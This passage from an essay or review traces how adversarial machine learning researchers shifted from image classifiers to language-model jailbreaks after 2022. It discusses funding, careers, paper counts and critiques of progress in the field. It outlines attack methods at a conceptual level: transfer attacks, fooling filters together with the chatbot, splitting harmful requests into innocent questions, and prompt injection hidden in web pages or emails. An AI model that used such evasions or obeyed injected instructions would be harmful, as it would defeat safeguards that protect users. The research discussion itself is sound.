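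Zou, Wang and colleagues write that their 2023 work set off a "gold rush of research" on jailbreaks and defenses. Their summary, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, is on the website of the security company Gray Swan, which has an interest in making that claim. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to *Lessons from Zico Kolter*, a profile on a personal website.

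Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the early image defenses, joined Google after finishing his doctorate in 2018 and left for Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research on security flaws, and that he expected to have more influence at a company that trains the largest models, where he could affect a model's design before its release. He had also considered founding a nonprofit, which several potential funders were interested in supporting, and briefly considered a faculty job. He decided that he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs, which is most of what a professor with a large group does.

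He did not work only on language models at either employer. ML Anthology's list of his 2025 publications includes two papers that are recognizably part of the older field of adversarial robustness. One, written with Florian Tramèr and others, explains why small changes to pictures do not reliably protect artists from image generators. The other is the test of AI agents on published image defenses.

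Chaowei Xiao received one of Open Philanthropy's last known robustness grants, in August 2022. Waseda's list for August 2026 includes him as an author of a paper about attacks on language-model services in which an attacker splits a request among identities that the service cannot link. The terms of his grant would have allowed this change of topic.

MIT and Tübingen are missing from this comparison, although both were central to the field in 2019. Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Wieland Brendel of Tübingen wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, with seven others. Mądry went on leave to OpenAI in 2023. Nobody seems to have published an account of how either university's robustness researchers divided their time after 2022, and their earlier record is no guide to it. The 2019 guide suggests why changing subject may have felt natural. It justified research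 on defenses partly by the threat of real attackers and partly as a way to measure how differently humans and machines make decisions, and both reasons apply to language models as well as to image classifiers.

### What the paper counts measure

Histories of a few prominent people are weak evidence about a field. A count of papers by topic would be better, but none seems to track attacks and defenses for image classifiers separately. Several published counts come close, but each has a problem.

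Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, and the share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. "Robustness" ranked seventh on their list of popular topics, with modest and uneven growth. Because the five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, a topic needed more than twice as many papers to keep its share, and they conclude that robustness was diluted.

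Their ranking also gives robustness a trend score of 0.00, but this means little because they scaled the scores so that language models get 1. Reinforcement learning also gets 0.00, although its papers increased almost ninefold. A more serious problem is that the keyword "robustness" is ambiguous. It can mean resistance to blur, noise or unfamiliar data as well as to attackers, and by 2025 it could equally mean resistance to jailbreaks. The number of image papers could therefore have fallen while the keyword's count rose.

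Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. "AI safety" grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This category covers work on highly capable systems, including their security, while the robustness of narrow models falls in a separate category with uncertainty and explanation. If a researcher switched from adversarial stickers to jailbreaks, their new papers would therefore count as "AI safety", and that category's share would grow even if the total amount of robustness research stayed the same.

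Silva reports that, within safety, a group of topics including robustness, defenses, capability control and threat modeling rose from 18% to 60% of papers. That increase is large, but it started from about six papers, or 18% of the roughly 35 that made up safety's 0.5% share in 2020. The group is also too broad to show how many of the later papers came from people who used to study images.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined fastest are all in machine learning, and they include graph learning and the theory of fairness but not robustness. This is mild evidence against a collapse in robustness research, but a decline only in robustness work on images could be hidden inside a broader topic, and the data end in 2024, the year GARD ended.

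*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) provides a much smaller count, covering six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing. The workshop had no papers on robustness and attacks in 2021 or 2022, then five to eight each year from 2023 to 2026. Earlier work altered a model's inputs, while later work often uses the model to help build the attack. The count includes only 27 papers, though, and papers from a language workshop are not evidence of what happened to research on images.

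The best evidence that the older field survived is Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* describes how a group there trained a classifier on those entries and used it to continue the list. By September 1, 2026, the classifier had picked out 2,806 new papers, or roughly 240 a month. The August titles range from clothing that hides people from detectors to jailbreaks, so the total mixes old and new subjects. Sorting the whole list by type of model and year would show fairly directly whether the older field survived.

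Language models took up a much larger share of research after 2022, and researchers continued to do a large amount of work on adversarial examples. It is unknown whether the number of papers on image robustness rose or fell.

### Testing the causes against the dates

The dates of individual papers and programs are easier to establish than the trend, and they rule out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
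|---|---|
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy opens its first large alignment call |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Maryland posts its watermark; Open Philanthropy makes its last robustness grant with a known date |
| Summer 2023 | Carnegie Mellon publishes its attack on chatbots |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy opens its call for tests of language-model agents |
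| Early 2024 | GARD's planned 48 months end |
| March 2025 | Carlini leaves Google DeepMind for Anthropic |

Maryland published on language models about a year before GARD's planned end, so the loss of funding did not push it out of image research. The search for the next award could have contributed, since a professor would have been writing proposals in 2022 or 2023, when language models were the obvious topic, but this would not explain why Carnegie Mellon, with no known GARD award, changed subject in the same half-year. The end of GARD may have had more effect later, by removing money that could have paid a new student to work on images in 2025.

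ChatGPT's release fits the dates best. The Maryland paper cites an AI safety lecture that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, so the researchers were following the subject closely when ChatGPT appeared. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limits of language models, finds that topics shifted in the second quarter of 2023 and that concern with adversarial attacks rose sharply in machine learning papers late that year. Researchers in nearly every branch of AI moved toward language models at about this time, so it would have been more surprising if the robustness groups had not.

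Slow progress on images had been a problem for years by then. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how the best CIFAR-10 results had improved up to 2020. At that rate, accuracy under attack would have reached roughly 90% within about four years, but progress slowed, after more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples. The record rose from about 66% in 2020 to 71% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic in 2023 could see that three years of work had raised the record by roughly five points. Slow progress may explain why people were ready to leave, but it does not explain why they left in 2023. Both Carlini and Kolter told their audiences that the problem people were leaving for was no easier.

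New calls for proposals came too late to start the robustness groups' move to language models. Open Philanthropy's first call that required work on language models opened ten months after the Maryland paper. Its 2021 call may have attracted some people, but robustness was not among its four directions. The later calls could have mattered a great deal to anyone who was undecided in 2024, and to groups that needed money for a second paper on language models.

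The influence of company hiring is difficult to date, because a job offer can affect a student long before anyone accepts it. Most of the publicly known moves came after researchers had switched to language models. Carlini moved from one company to another two years after the switch, for his own reasons, and Kolter's company grew out of the new research. Hiring probably did more to keep people working on language models than to bring them to the subject, though the salaries on offer may have influenced students in ways that publication records would not show.

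Computing costs could have either discouraged university groups from moving to language models or encouraged them. Rando and colleagues note that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, which should have kept universities away. But attacking a finished model is much cheaper, and open models were available from 2023. Competing on the image leaderboard had also become expensive, as the 2023 record relied on 50 million artificial training images. Cost therefore seems more likely to have affected which language-model problems a university group chose than whether it chose language models at all. Neither Kolter nor Carlini mentioned cost as a reason for moving.

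Most plausibly, ChatGPT and open models gave robustness researchers new systems to study when progress on the old benchmark had slowed, and funders and employers then made it hard to go back. The evidence for this explanation is limited to two well-documented groups and a coincidence of dates. A proper test would match the funders in each paper's acknowledgments to its topic, year by year, for groups with and without GARD awards.

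### What carried over

The transfer attack carried over from image classifiers to language models almost unchanged. The Carnegie Mellon group found, to its surprise, that attacks built on open language models often worked on closed commercial ones. Kolter admitted that nobody knew why. His best guess was that the models had learned from similar data, and he pointed to Mądry's work on images, which showed that classifiers use patterns that are meaningless to people but help with prediction.

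Researchers also remained skeptical of defenses when they turned to chatbots. A filter that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs is a model too, so an attacker can try to fool the filter and the chatbot together, as attackers learned to do with a classifier and its detector in 2017. Adversarial training returned, but someone with full access to the model can still look for a new attack after each round of training.

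Many of the methods for measuring success on images did not apply to text. Limiting an attack to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 has no obvious equivalent for a sentence. Mathematical guarantees based on such limits are equally hard to adapt, so groups that specialized in certified defenses had to change their work more than groups that specialized in breaking defenses.

### Are the new problems harder?

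Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues think that adversarial machine learning researchers failed to solve their earlier problems and now work on problems they cannot define. The version of their paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, the set of permitted changes S and the loss L both have exact definitions for an image classifier, but they are hard to define for a jailbreak.

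Researchers studying jailbreaks first dropped the set S, which limits how much an attacker can change an input. Image researchers needed a limit small enough to leave the right answer unchanged, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. Jailbreaks need no such limit, because if a model should never explain how to build a bomb, it should not do so in reply to any prompt. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. That would have been pointless against an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate.

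The loss L is no better defined, because there is no formula for "harmful". Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can make a defense look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. A defender then adds a filter that flags the same answers as the judge. The filter blocks those 80 and the judge misses the other 20, so the defense gets a perfect score even though 20 harmful answers still reach the user.

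Even with S and L settled, the attacker's search is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, whereas automated methods had done better on images. This part of the argument relies on research from 2024 and may no longer hold, because AI agents have improved so much since then.

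Poisoning researchers lost the ability to run their experiments when they turned to language models. Levine and Feizi could train 3,000 small classifiers to measure how many poisoned images their defense would tolerate. A proper version of this experiment for a language model would require a university to train large models from scratch, with and without poisoned data.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. A company can change a commercial model without announcing it, so a second group may be testing a different system from the first. A defense can also score well by refusing every request, and language models have no single test of usefulness that would reveal this, as clean accuracy does for a classifier. Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that he could check an image defense in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

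The argument is weakest for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Rando and colleagues concede that success is often easy to define in this case, for example as whether the agent sent an email it should not have sent. They still object that the attacker can write anything and that realistic test environments take a lot of work to build. These obstacles are serious, but they are more like the problems of ordinary computer security than like a problem that can't be defined.

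Rando and colleagues also raise several objections to their own position. One is that the field is finally working on real security and only looks worse because its old problem was artificial. This objection has considerable force, since few attackers ever needed to keep each pixel's change below 8 steps, whereas people do try to jailbreak chatbots. But working on a more relevant problem does not make it easier to tell whether a defense works, so a field can become more useful to study even as progress becomes harder.

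An attacker can get around a chatbot's refusal to discuss explosives by dividing a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, as in the 2026 paper that Xiao co-wrote. A chatbot that refused all such questions would be of little use to a chemistry student. This is a problem for another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images because a chatbot can refuse a whole topic, while a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and others "cat."

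An audience member at Carlini's talk asked whether text might be easier to defend than images because an attacker has less room to work in. An image has about a million continuous values, while a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini agreed that this could make the problem easier, but said that would be little comfort if nobody could verify the solution. Kolter found some support for the idea that text is easier to defend. His group's automated search sometimes rediscovered tricks that people had already found by hand, which suggests that there may be fewer effective attacks than the number of possible prompts implies.

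Companies would reply that they don't need a perfect model because they can surround it with filters and monitoring, and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated, secret systems and that stopping most attacks is different from stopping the worst one. Which standard matters depends on the harm, since fewer failures may be good enough when the result is a rude answer, but even one may be too many when the result is help with a weapon.

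Their recommendation is less drastic than their title suggests. They say a vague definition of harm may be acceptable in a paper that shows a real weakness in a real system, because the danger is plain. A paper meant to advance the science should address a problem narrow enough to measure, such as jailbreaks restricted to an opening passage of fixed length, although researchers have mostly avoided artificial limits of this sort. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* makes a similar case and recommends that universities spend less effort on beating commercial models and more on open models and shared leaderboards.

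Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first, and said that if a problem does, "you're going to lose."
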